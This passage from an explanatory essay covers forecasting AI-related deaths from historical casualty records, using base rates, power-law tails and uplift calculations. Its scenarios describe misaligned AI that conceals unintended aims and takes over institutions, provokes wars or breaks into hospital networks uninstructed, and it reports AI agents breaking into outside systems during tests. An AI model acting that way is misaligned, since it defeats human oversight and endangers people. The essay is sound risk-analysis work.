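# Which AI harms can be forecast from historical casualty records

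## What casualty records are and the two ways AI can cause harm

A casualty record lists past events of one kind, such as wars, terrorist attacks or epidemics, and the number of deaths in each. Researchers, insurers and governments use these records to estimate how often rare disasters will happen and how many people they will kill. Some analysts now want similar estimates for disasters in which artificial intelligence (AI) plays a part. Whether casualty records can help them depends on how the AI would cause the deaths.

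In the first, a militant group asks a chatbot how to make a bomb more powerful and how to carry out the attack, then commits the same kind of bombing that such groups have committed for decades. This already happens to some degree. *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich found that members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, use AI for bomb-building and tactics. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), describes plots in Europe and North America whose planners used chatbots.

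In the second case, companies and ministries hand more and more of their work to an AI system. The system pursues an aim that its developers never intended, conceals this, and gains control of the institutions that depend on it, which nobody can then take back. This outcome, which no developer, user or government wanted, might kill a great many people or none.

A forecaster can learn quite a lot about the bombing from past deaths because there are many earlier bombings to count, though the chatbot changes some of the numbers. No dataset includes an earlier takeover, and it isn't obvious that a list of other disasters can substitute for one.

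### Base rates, reference classes and exposure

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, per year or per opportunity. Suppose there were 1,000 terrorist attacks worldwide over 40 years that each killed at least ten people. (These numbers are invented.) The base rate of such attacks is then 25 a year.

That number depends on the reference class, which is the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar enough to the case in question to count. For the chatbot-assisted bombing, it could be all terrorist attacks, all bombings, or only the bombings by that one group. Narrowing the class removes events that have little in common with the case, but it may leave too few to support any estimate. No formula settles the choice, so two careful people can get different base rates from the same dataset by choosing different reference classes.

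The count also needs a denominator, called exposure, which is the number of years, attempts or systems in which the event could have happened. Without it, a count of zero can't be interpreted. An event that happens once a century on average will leave a ten-year record empty about nine times out of ten, so an empty decade is weak evidence that the event is impossible. Calendar years are sometimes the wrong unit. Nobody hijacked a plane in the eighteenth century because there were no planes, so those years are not evidence about airport security. Measuring exposure in attempts is also difficult, because a dataset of deaths usually leaves out plots that failed or that the police stopped.

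### How often, and how many die

Any forecast of deaths has two parts: how often events occur, and how many people die in each. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on estimating catastrophic losses from advanced AI, take the standard way of writing this from insurance mathematics:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events up to time t, each Z is the loss in one event, and X(t) is the total loss. In the simplest version, events arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), and each loss is drawn independently from the same distribution. Expected deaths then equal the yearly rate of events times the number of years times the average deaths per event.

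Separating the number of attacks from the deaths per attack is useful because AI can change one without changing the other. A chatbot increases the number of attacks if it coaches people who would otherwise have given up, and the deaths per attack if it improves an experienced bomb-maker's work.

Forecasters often care less about total deaths than about the chance of a disaster above some size. For this they can use the exceedance rate, which is the expected number of events per year with at least x deaths. It equals the yearly rate of all events multiplied by the share of them that reach x, and the share is the harder of the two to estimate.

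### Heavy tails

Some quantities have a typical size. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the example of human height, since most adults are close to the average and nobody is five metres tall. City populations vary far more, with a few cities thousands of times larger than the smallest towns. Deaths in wars and terrorist attacks are distributed much more like city populations than like heights. Statisticians call such quantities heavy-tailed, meaning that the few largest events account for much of the total and that events far larger than any yet seen remain possible.

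Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) show how strange heavy-tailed distributions are in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* by imagining that the heights of Americans followed one, with roughly the real average. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the power law. It gives the chance that an event kills at least x people as

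P(X ≥ x) = (x / m)^(−a), for x at or above m

where m is the smallest size at which the pattern holds, and a is the tail exponent. A smaller a means a heavier tail. Take the invented record of 1,000 attacks over 40 years, with m = 10 deaths, and let a be 1.4. Every tenfold increase in size then divides the number of attacks by 10^1.4, or about 25.

| Deaths, at least | Expected attacks in 40 years | Expected attacks per year (exceedance rate) |
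|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 100 | 40 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.0016 |

The average attack in this example kills 35 people, but half of the attacks kill 16 or fewer. The deadliest tenth account for about half of all the deaths, and the deadliest hundredth for more than a quarter. The expected number of attacks with at least 1,000 deaths over the next ten years is 0.4, which under a Poisson process means a 33% chance of at least one. If the worst attack so far had killed 3,000 people, the formula would still give about a 6% chance of an attack with 10,000 or more deaths in the next 40 years.

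The value of a also determines how reliable an average is. When a is 2 or less, the power law has infinite variance, so one huge event can greatly change the average of even a long record. When a is 1 or less, the mean is also infinite, and the average tends to keep rising as the record grows. Real deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, so the power law must stop holding at some point, but that limit is too high to make estimates from ordinary events much more stable.

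### Density exponent and tail exponent

Many papers report a different number, the density exponent, usually written α. It comes from the formula p(x) = C·x^(−α), which describes how thickly events cluster around the size x. The chance of an event of size x or larger is the sum of all the density from x upwards. As Newman shows, that sum is

P(X ≥ x) = ∫ₓ^∞ C·y^(−α) dy = (C / (α − 1)) · x^(−(α − 1))

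So the tail exponent is the density exponent minus one (a = α − 1). A density exponent of 2.4, for example, means a tail exponent of 1.4. The difference is one because the range from x to 2x is x wide. The number of events in that range is therefore proportional to the density times x, and the extra factor of x lowers the exponent by one.

The two are easy to mix up, and the resulting error is large. Someone who put 2.4 into the tail formula would divide by 250 at each tenfold step instead of 25. In the example above, this would lower the estimated chance of an attack with at least 1,000 deaths in the next decade from 33% to 0.4%.

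The fit is also uncertain. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), a standard reference on fitting such curves, warns that few phenomena follow a power law at every size and that one can rarely be certain that data come from a power law. This matters most at sizes beyond the largest event on record, where the forecast relies on the shape of the curve. Two curves can fit the observed attacks about equally well and still give quite different odds for a disaster ten times worse than any of them.

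### Force multiplier and takeover

The bombing is an example of AI as a force multiplier, where people use AI to cause more of a harm that people already cause, or to cause it more effectively. The quantity to estimate is uplift, the change AI makes to the risk, or to one factor of it, compared with the same situation without AI. The other way AI can cause harm is takeover by misaligned AI, a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In a takeover, such a system gains lasting control over what humanity can do, whether or not people die.

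Most surveys of AI risk make a similar distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm with AI, from misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews earlier taxonomies, many of which list malicious use and rogue AI separately.

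Those taxonomies sort harms by who or what causes them, but a forecaster needs to know whether a harm has happened before. Sorting by cause and sorting by precedent usually produce the same groups. An exception is when somebody uses AI to create an unprecedented threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts this as misuse, but it doesn't multiply any recorded harm. Many other AI harms, such as lost jobs, are neither force multiplication nor takeover.

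For terrorism, the force-multiplier view has some support. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the result of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The prediction could be wrong, but if it's right, the old attack data will stay relevant because militants will keep doing roughly what the data describe.

Takeover has no such starting point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, discusses "loss of control", a broader category of scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It calls these scenarios hypothesised and says that experts disagree widely about them. Some find them implausible, while others think that even human extinction is a plausible result. Based on evidence published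 before December 2025, the report judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities to cause such a scenario. If that judgement was correct, the years up to then add almost nothing to the exposure, and the absence of takeovers in them is about as informative as the absence of hijackings before aircraft existed. A takeover also need not kill anyone, so a casualty record could show zero deaths from one that had already succeeded.

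Many scenarios mix the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a person could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be freer. That would begin as misuse and might end like a takeover. Conversely, a misaligned system could seek control through cyberattacks or by provoking a war, and wars have a long casualty record. Carpenter and colleagues allow for such mixtures in their scheme for writing catastrophe scenarios, which labels each action as human, machine, joint or natural. A forecaster can similarly analyze a mixed scenario step by step. Deaths in a war that an AI system provoked might well resemble deaths in earlier wars, but the forecaster would need other evidence to estimate the chance that the system provokes one.

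### What extrapolation assumes

Anyone who carries figures from a casualty record into the future relies on three assumptions:

1. The same process produces the past events and the future ones.
2. The parameters of that process, such as its yearly rate and its tail exponent, are stable, or the forecaster knows how they are changing.
3. The record covers enough exposure.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) treat the sizes of deadly attacks worldwide as independent draws from one distribution. They concede that this is an uncommon way to think about terrorism, since local events mostly drive individual groups. They defend it by citing work that found the same broad pattern across different weapons, target countries and decades. That is decent evidence that a bombing planned with a chatbot fits the same distribution as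 other bombings. It doesn't help forecast an AI takeover, because how militants choose targets has no bearing on whether training produces an AI system with unintended aims.

Stability is harder to defend. Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, objected that attacks do not arrive at a constant rate and that their frequency can swing widely within several years. Death tolls also depend on the policing and hospitals of their time, so the parameters change as these defences improve or worsen. Forecasters can still extrapolate. If they know that AI has doubled the number of attacks, 25 a year becomes 50 and the rest of the calculation stays the same. But if AI might have multiplied the number by anything from 1.1 to 10, that uncertainty alone gives the forecast a ninefold range, however good the old data are.

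A heavy tail greatly increases the exposure needed to estimate how often the largest events occur. In the invented example, the expected number of attacks with at least 1,000 deaths is 1.6 in 40 years. By chance alone, about a fifth of such 40-year periods would contain none, and another fifth would contain three or more. Counting only the largest events therefore gives a very poor estimate of their rate, so researchers fit a curve to the more numerous smaller ones.

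Carpenter and colleagues raise a deeper worry, that people tend to assume the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. They call this the Lucretius problem, following the writer Nassim Taleb. They divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. A heavy-tailed curve only partly solves the problem, because it allows for a bombing worse than any in the data but not for a different kind of catastrophe.

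### When a new harm inherits a record

A new harm inherits a casualty record when a forecaster can use the record's frequency, its distribution of deaths, or both to forecast the harm after a stated adjustment. The chatbot-assisted bombing can inherit both. A forecaster might assume a fifth more attacks a year, with no change in their size, and a critic who thinks a fifth is too low can redo the calculation with a higher number. Other harms inherit only the frequency or only the distribution. For example, a forecaster might use past epidemics to estimate the distribution of deaths in an attack with an engineered pathogen, but would still need other evidence for how often anyone will attempt one.

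Any adjustment to a base rate has to be explicit, and the forecast still has to depend partly on the historical record. If a forecaster multiplies a base rate by a thousand on a hunch, nearly all of the answer comes from the hunch. AI takeover has no casualty record of its own, so a forecast based on records would have to use those of wars, coups or epidemics. Anyone who proposes this has to show that the process behind those deaths would also operate in a takeover.

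## Deciding whether a scenario belongs to a recorded kind of harm

A bombing planned with a chatbot clearly belongs with earlier bombings, but other scenarios are harder to place. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) might break into a hospital's network and shut down its computers without being told to. Criminals have shut down hospital computers many times, and the effect on patients might be the same. Whether the record of those crimes helps forecast the agent's intrusion depends on which similarities matter.

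### How taxonomies divide AI risk

Published taxonomies of AI risk don't show whether a scenario belongs to a recorded kind of harm, because most of them sort risks by source or by type of impact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses. The malfunctions group includes both chatbots' false statements, which users see every day, and loss of control, which remains hypothetical. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts non-military risks by impact into five areas. One of these, catastrophic and existential risks, covers both AI that makes dangerous weapons easier to develop and AI that escapes human control. A forecaster can learn something about an engineered pathogen from past epidemics, but very little about an AI system that escapes control.

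Other schemes have the same limitation. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and co-authors divided catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses the categories of misuse, accidents and systemic harms, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in 2019.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin names a historical precedent for each of six risks. The precedent for biological and similar weapons is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. For cyberattacks, it is the Stuxnet worm, which reportedly put 1,000 Iranian centrifuges out of action, and for a sudden loss of control, it is the Chilean military's coup of 1973. Chin also rates each risk on seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether a human or an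 AI causes it, but assigns no probabilities. The precedents can't be used to estimate them. For example, the coup was picked because it resembles the scenario, and there is no count of the situations in which a coup could have happened but didn't. As Chin acknowledges, it was also carried out entirely by humans.

Martin briefly treats precedent as a criterion in its own right in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Martin calls AI-driven war "a problem with more precedent than AGI takeover" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as humans across the board), but doesn't say how much precedent is enough or what one may calculate from it. Martin acknowledges that the report's scores for how likely each scenario is rest on intuition.

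### Steinhardt's count of past catastrophes

Another approach is to start with past disasters and identify what caused them. For *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour. He left out technological disasters because their death tolls were much smaller, and genocides because the war figures often already included them. He then made one dataset of every event that killed at least 0.1% of the people alive when it began, and another of what he calls strict catastrophes, which killed at least 1% in less than a decade.

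| Kind of event | Killed at least 0.1% of humanity | Killed at least 1% within a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Wars | 33 | 5 |
| Famines | 28 | 8 |
| Epidemics | 15 | 4 |
| Forced labour | 6 | 0 |
| Natural disasters | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 85 | 17 |

Eleven of the strict catastrophes have happened since 1500, a base rate of about 2% a year. Among these larger events, a tenfold increase in the share of humanity killed makes an event roughly ten times rarer (a tail exponent of 1). That gives 0.2% a year for events that kill 10% of humanity, or about a 5% chance of one in 25 years. The same curve implies only about one such event since 1500, so the 0.2% estimate depends heavily on the curve having the right shape. The curve overpredicts smaller events, giving 0.2 a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, while Steinhardt counted 0.08 a year.

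He acknowledges that the data are rough. Many old death tolls are partly guesswork, and the Taiping Rebellion appears twice, as a war and as a famine. The recorded rate also jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s for every kind of event, even famines, which better technology should have made rarer. He concludes that many earlier disasters are probably missing from the data.

Steinhardt argues that old base rates remain meaningful despite modern technology, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale. He concludes that a new technology can't put the risk far above the base rate just by being new. Forecasters should worry about technologies that share properties with past causes of catastrophes. To find those properties, he also studied extinctions of other species. About 34% of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago,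 compared with roughly 4% expected at the normal rate. According to the review he relied on, humans caused these extinctions and a changing climate made them worse.

His final list of drivers has five entries:

- very large natural events
- self-replicating organisms to which the victims have not adapted, such as new pathogens and invasive species
- coordinated groups of humans
- political repression or disruption
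- the after-effects of other catastrophes

He finds several of these in AI. Software can copy itself and adapt quickly, developers could probably train AI systems to coordinate in much larger groups than humans can, and job losses could cause political unrest.

### Whether shared causes mean a shared rate

Sorting scenarios by cause is better than sorting them by the label "technology", because it groups a pathogen designed with AI with smallpox rather than with the telephone.

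The claim that new technology alone doesn't raise the rate is shakier. Steinhardt never counts the technologies. If there had been 100 major ones, each with a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them did, so even 100 harmless technologies wouldn't firmly rule out a 3% risk from the next one. The result also depends on which cause the deaths are attributed to. Steinhardt notes that disease caused most deaths in the European colonization of the Americas, but ships carried those diseases across the Atlantic. Martin observes that new technologies have often been destructive through wars, and a dataset like this one lists those deaths under war.

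A bigger problem is that a scenario can share a cause with past catastrophes without sharing their rate. All 17 strict catastrophes were wars, famines or epidemics, but most wars and outbreaks never came near killing 1% of humanity. To estimate a rate from a cause, a forecaster would have to count everything that had the cause, including all the germs and armies that did little damage. Nobody has that count for "self-replicators" or "coordinated groups", and Steinhardt doesn't claim to. His 15% estimate for the next 25 years combines 5% from history with 10 percentage points for AI, which he describes as his personal expectation and leaves for a later essay to justify.

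A shared cause is a good reason to look at a record, but it justifies using the record's numbers only if the rest of the process is also the same.

### Four questions to ask

There is no standard test for whether a scenario belongs to a recorded kind of harm. The four questions below combine the taxonomies' categories for who causes a harm with Steinhardt's interest in how past disasters unfolded. Nobody has checked these questions against outcomes.

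1. Who decides to do the harm?
2. Through which steps does it reach its victims?
3. What has ended such events in the past, and does that still hold?
4. Does the record count the same thing, and was there exposure?

Who decides to cause harm mainly affects how often it happens. The yearly number of terrorist attacks depends on how many people want to commit one, how many of them fear prison or death, and how many the police catch first. These factors still apply to a militant who uses a chatbot, because the militant has to make the same decision, but they don't apply to an AI system that acts by itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, reports the same gap in cybersecurity, where standard risk frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and do not account for AI systems as attackers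 in their own right. In some disasters nobody intends harm, and a forecaster should then look for a record of accidents.

How a harm reaches its victims matters mainly for estimating the number of deaths. Ransomware, software that locks files until somebody pays, doesn't kill anyone directly, but patients may die because an ambulance has to go to a more distant hospital or a test result comes too late. A list of bombings would be a poor basis for estimating those deaths, even if the same group had carried out both kinds of attack for the same reasons.

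A casualty record doesn't show what ended the events in it, so it is easy to forget to ask. Terrorist campaigns run short of attackers, defenders adapt, losing armies surrender, and epidemics burn out when the disease no longer finds enough people to infect. These limits hold down the largest events most. If one disappears, ordinary events may look the same as before while the tail gets much heavier.

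Steinhardt's discussion of extinctions includes a good example. Predators rarely wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and because a predator that eats nearly all of its prey starves. Neither limit applied to humans who landed on remote islands, since the animals there had no defences against human hunters and the humans could live on other food. Anyone who had estimated the danger from the record of other predators would have badly underestimated it.

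Even when a scenario involves the same process as the recorded harm, the counts may be unreliable. The World Internet Conference reports that an OECD monitor recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards from the media in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025. Press coverage and collection methods affect both totals, so the real number of incidents may have grown by much more or much less. The period used for the baseline also has to suit the purpose of the forecast. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes its baseline mostly from years before attackers widely used AI, which makes sense if the aim is to measure how much risk AI adds. No such period helps with loss of control, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says that these scenarios have no baseline.

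### Four possible verdicts

Because a scenario can inherit frequency without deaths per event, or the reverse, there are four verdicts:

- Both: the same sort of people decide, the harm reaches its victims in the same way, the old limits still hold, and somebody has counted the deaths over enough exposure.
- Frequency only: people decide to do it for the reasons they always have, but the steps or the limits have changed, or nobody has counted the deaths.
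- Deaths per event only: the steps and limits are familiar, but the decision-maker is new or past attempts are too few to give a rate.
- Neither.

Forecasters moving down this list lose data to check their estimates against, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) illustrates. It defines risk as N × P × H, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm if it does. For cyberattacks, forecasters can base all three terms on observed frequencies from sources such as breach reports, and anyone can use later data to correct a wrong estimate. Such data are better on money and stolen files than on deaths. Experts can also estimate the terms for sophisticated biological attacks, but the modern base rate is effectively zero, so they have no attacks to check the estimates against.

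### Six scenarios

| Scenario | Who decides? | Steps to the victims | What has ended such events, and does it hold? | Same count, and exposure? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-assisted bombing | Militants | A blast, as before | Too few capable attackers, and police; mostly holds | Deaths counted for decades | Both |
| Ransomware on hospitals | Criminals | Late or missing treatment | Payment or restored backups; holds | Many attacks, but few counts of deaths | Frequency only |
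| A novice's engineered pathogen | One person or a small group | Infection, as in natural epidemics | Too few people left to infect, and public health measures; uncertain | Many epidemics, almost no such attacks | Deaths per event only, roughly |
| False alarm that starts a nuclear war | Leaders whom a machine has misled | Nuclear strikes | Somebody doubted the alarm; weaker with more automation | Some false alarms, no such war | Frequency only, as an upper limit |
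| AI agent that enters a hospital network uninstructed | No human | Late or missing treatment | Staff shut it out; a ransom may not help | Very short exposure, few counts of deaths | Neither, so far |
| Takeover without deaths | No human | None that a count of deaths would show | No case to learn from | Almost no exposure | Neither |

Some of these entries are debatable. For the bombing, the shortage of capable attackers may not last, but a forecaster can allow for that by raising the estimated frequency of attacks.

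The pathogen matches past epidemics only roughly because a designer could choose features that natural diseases seldom combine, such as high lethality and a long period in which carriers seem healthy. Epidemic records also include only diseases that spread, and most novices would probably produce something that doesn't. Past epidemics can therefore at best indicate how many people would die once an outbreak is under way.

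False alarms of nuclear attack have happened several times, and none has led to war. Seventy years without a nuclear war make very high annual rates implausible, but they don't show that the danger is small, because even at a rate of 4% a year there would be about a 6% chance of getting through 70 years without one. Martin lists automated systems that miscalculate among the ways AI could set off an unintended escalation, and these would change the rate. Past wars are also a poor basis for estimating the number of deaths. Japan, the only country to suffer nuclear attack in a war, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in 1945, and surrender would do little to limit deaths in a war that lasts an hour.

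The two hospital cases involve the same damage but get different verdicts. If researchers began to count deaths from hospital computer failures, ransomware would move up to "both". The agent might move up to "deaths per event only", although its intrusions could last longer than a gang's, because a gang has a reason to restore the files once the hospital pays. The frequency of the agent's intrusions would stay unknown for now, even though AI agents broke into outside systems during tests in 2026.

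### Splitting a mixed scenario

Historical records apply to the beginning of many scenarios but not to the end. A forecaster can write such a scenario as a chain of steps, ask the four questions about each step, and split the chain where the record stops applying. Engineers have long broken down disasters this way. Jackson and colleagues describe how the 1975 US Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a catastrophic nuclear accident by dividing it into smaller failures and giving each a probability.

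One of Martin's invented scenarios shows where the split between steps with and without historical precedent might fall. Government-backed hackers attack an enemy country's financial system with a computer virus. The virus adapts as it spreads through AI systems that by then run much of banking, health care and defence, and causes a general collapse. Governments have backed hackers before, and viruses have spread far beyond their targets, so a forecaster can estimate the frequency of the early steps from past cyberattacks. There is no record of the later step, in which the failure passes from one AI system to another, because no past attack had such a network to spread through. The forecaster has to estimate the chance of collapse from tests of those systems or from expert judgement.

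In other scenarios the record applies only to the end. Suppose a misaligned AI system tries to provoke a war. The exceedance rate is then

R(x) = r × q × S(x)

where r is the number of such attempts per year, q is the chance that an attempt leads to war, and S(x) is the share of wars that kill at least x people. Only S(x) can come from the casualty record. With invented values of 0.01 for r, 0.05 for q and 0.1 for the share of wars that kill a million people, R is 0.00005, or one such war in 20,000 years. Someone who thinks that r is 1 gets one in 200 years. No amount of data on past wars can decide between them, and it's more honest to publish r and q separately than to give only the product.

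Each factor, even S(x), has to be right for the cases that have passed through the earlier steps, and those cases may be unusual. An AI system that wanted a war for its own purposes might wait until the war would be exceptionally large. Estimating S(x) from past wars, most of which began for other reasons, would then give too low a figure.

Adding up separately calculated harms can also give too low a total. Bales argues that harms from AI could interact and do much more damage together than the sum of each alone. One example is an epidemic that arrives while hospital computers are down. Historical records include some interactions, since the worst epidemics struck populations that famine had weakened, but they can't include combinations that have never happened.

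### Two common errors

A forecaster can easily choose the reference class that gives the answer they wanted. Steinhardt counts famines, major wars and epidemics together and finds 16 catastrophes in the first half of the twentieth century and three in the second. From the same study, a writer could report about one catastrophe every three years by using the first half, one every 17 years by using the second, or none by counting only catastrophes that a new technology caused by itself. The four questions don't remove this choice, but forecasters have less freedom to pick a favourite if they answer the questions before calculating and then report the result for every class that passes.

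The opposite mistake is to see a familiar weapon and assume that the process behind it is familiar too. For sudden loss of control, Chin uses a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, creates bioweapons and builds drones. Past epidemics are a poor guide to the death toll in this scenario, even though the weapon is a disease. They ended partly because nobody was trying to keep them going, whereas this AI could release a second pathogen against the survivors of the first and continue until it had what it wanted.

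## Calculating how AI changes the frequency and size of recorded harms

When a scenario inherits both frequency and deaths per event from a record, as the chatbot-assisted bombing does, the forecaster still has to work out what AI does to the numbers. Write N(x) for the exceedance rate at x deaths. If deaths follow a power law,

N(x) = λ (x / x₀)^(−a)

where x₀ is the smallest size at which the power law holds (called m in the earlier example), λ is the yearly number of events of at least that size, and a is the tail exponent.

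Suppose a hypothetical harm has 100 events a year that each kill at least 10 people, and a is 1.4. The rate of events with at least 1,000 deaths is then 100 × 100^(−1.4) = 0.158 a year, or about one every six years. For at least a million deaths, the rate is 100 × 100,000^(−1.4) = 0.00001 a year. Few weapons could kill a million people, so the second figure only shows how the far tail behaves.

### More events

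The number of events λ is the number of attempts per year times the chance that an attempt succeeds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses the term volume uplift for the factor by which AI multiplies attempts, and efficacy uplift for the factor by which it multiplies the chance of success. Call their product k. The new exceedance rate is

N′(x) = kλ (x / x₀)^(−a) = k N(x)

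Because k doesn't depend on x, the rate rises by the same factor at every size. For example, doubling the number of events doubles both the number that kill 1,000 people and the number that kill a million.

This assumes that the extra events have the same distribution of sizes as the old ones. Data on terrorism give some support for this assumption. Clauset and Woodard report that deadly attacks worldwide rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8.3%. They therefore forecast the next decade by changing only the number of attacks. Their power-law model gave a 12% chance of at least one attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 46% if there were 2,000, and 94% if there were 10,000.

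Each step in that forecast multiplies the number of attacks by five, but the probability of at least one attack rises by less because it can't exceed 100%. The forecaster therefore multiplies the expected number of events by k, then converts the result to a probability, using 1 − e^(−expected number) if events occur independently.

Clauset and colleagues had earlier drawn a somewhat different conclusion from the same database. In data up to mid-2006, they found that less severe attacks had become relatively more frequent, while the frequency of the most severe attacks had hardly changed. If AI mostly helps amateurs who commit small attacks, a similar shift could happen, and a k measured on all attacks would be too high for the largest ones.

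### More deaths in every event

Now suppose that the number of events stays the same but each kills s times as many people. An event that now kills x people would previously have killed x/s, so

N′(x) = N(x / s) = λ (x / (s x₀))^(−a) = s^a N(x)

With a = 1.4, doubling the deaths in every event multiplies the rate of events that kill at least 1,000 people by 2^1.4, or 2.64. The rate more than doubles because events that used to kill between 500 and 999 people now kill at least 1,000, and they outnumber the events that already did. Total deaths only double. When a is below 1, as in some estimates for wars, multiplying the deaths in every event by s multiplies the rate of large events by less than s.

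Anyone who looks only at events with ten or more deaths may be unable to tell this change from an increase in frequency. Events that would have killed five to nine people now kill at least ten, so they enter the count. If the power law also holds for those events, the count rises from 100 to 264 a year and the distribution above ten deaths keeps the same shape. The distinction doesn't matter for forecasting large events, since both explanations give the same rate at 1,000 deaths.

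Real records often depart from the power law at small sizes, so the count at ten deaths can mislead. It's safer to compare the counts at a larger size, at least s times x₀, because every event in the new count then comes from the part of the old distribution that the power law described.

### A heavier tail

If the exponent falls from a to b and the number of events with at least x₀ deaths stays the same, the ratio of the new rate to the old is

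N′(x) / N(x) = (x / x₀)^(−b) / (x / x₀)^(−a) = (x / x₀)^(a−b)

The ratio is 1 at x₀ and grows with x. When a falls from 1.4 to 1.2, events with at least 100 deaths become 1.6 times as frequent, and events with at least a million deaths become ten times as frequent.

| Change | At least 1,000 deaths, per year | At least a million deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.158 | 0.00001 |
| Twice as many events | 0.317 (× 2) | 0.00002 (× 2) |
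| Twice the deaths in every event | 0.418 (× 2.64) | 0.000026 (× 2.64) |
| Exponent falls from 1.4 to 1.2 | 0.398 (× 2.5) | 0.0001 (× 10) |

The values in the last two rows are almost equal at 1,000 deaths but differ nearly fourfold at a million. If AI makes events more frequent or deadlier, a forecaster can measure the increase among ordinary events and apply it to the largest ones, so the old record stays usable. This method fails if AI changes the exponent, because the yearly count of events with at least ten deaths is still 100.

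Whether AI would change the exponent depends on what produces the power law in the first place, and researchers don't agree on that. Clauset and colleagues proposed a toy model of terrorism in which longer planning makes an attack deadlier but also gives the police more time to stop it. Suppose potential deaths grow with planning time t as x = x₀e^(gt), and the chance that the plan survives that long falls as e^(−dt). An attack with x deaths takes a planning time of ln(x/x₀)/g, so the share of plans that get that far is

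e^(−dt) = (x / x₀)^(−d/g)

This is a power law with a = d/g. The formula printed in the paper inverts the two rates, but the paper's remark that a slight advantage for the state puts a just above 1 fits d/g. If AI raised the growth rate g by a sixth, a would fall from 1.4 to 1.2. A modest improvement in planning has a large effect because it compounds over the length of the plan.

*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) analyses a rival model that gives a different answer. In this model, militants form cells that merge and fall apart, and the deaths in an attack are proportional to the size of the cell. The tail exponent is 1.5 whether cells fall apart because of quarrels, arrests or anything else. AI surveillance that broke up cells faster would therefore not change the exponent, and AI that increased every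 member's lethality equally would change only s. AI could still change the exponent if it helped big cells more than small ones.

Both models can produce exponents close to those measured for terrorism, so a close match doesn't show which model is right. Clauset and Wiegel concede that nobody had systematically tested their model's assumptions.

AI could also make the tail heavier by changing the mix of events. Suppose that one event in a hundred involves a new method with an exponent of 0.7, while the other 99 keep an exponent of 1.40. Events with at least 1,000 deaths become about a quarter more frequent. Those with at least a million deaths become more than 30 times as frequent, and nearly all of these involve the new method. A single exponent fitted to all the events would fall only to about 1.39.

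### A higher limit on deaths

Clauset and colleagues suggest that the choice of weapon, the target or the attackers' resources might limit how many people an attack can kill. If M is the most deaths possible, the exceedance rate for x up to M becomes

N(x) = λ [(x / x₀)^(−a) − (M / x₀)^(−a)] / [1 − (M / x₀)^(−a)]

If M is 10,000 in the invented example and AI gives attackers access to a method that raises M to 10 million, the rate of events with at least 1,000 deaths goes from 0.152 to 0.158 a year, a change too small to notice. The rate for at least 5,000 deaths rises by about 60%, and the rate for at least a million deaths goes from zero to just under 0.00001 a year.

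The old record is weak evidence of where the limit was. Even with no limit, the example gives an expected 0.67 events with 5,000 or more deaths in 40 years, so about half of all 40-year records would contain none. An analyst with such a record could easily fall into the Lucretius problem and set M too low. *The Effect of Limited Sample Sizes* (2016), a paper on power laws in solar data, notes that researchers often observe an upper cut-off and that fitting one takes a more complicated formula than usual. For deaths, better evidence about a limit usually comes from outside the record, such as the number of people within reach of the weapon.

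### How many events reveal a changed exponent

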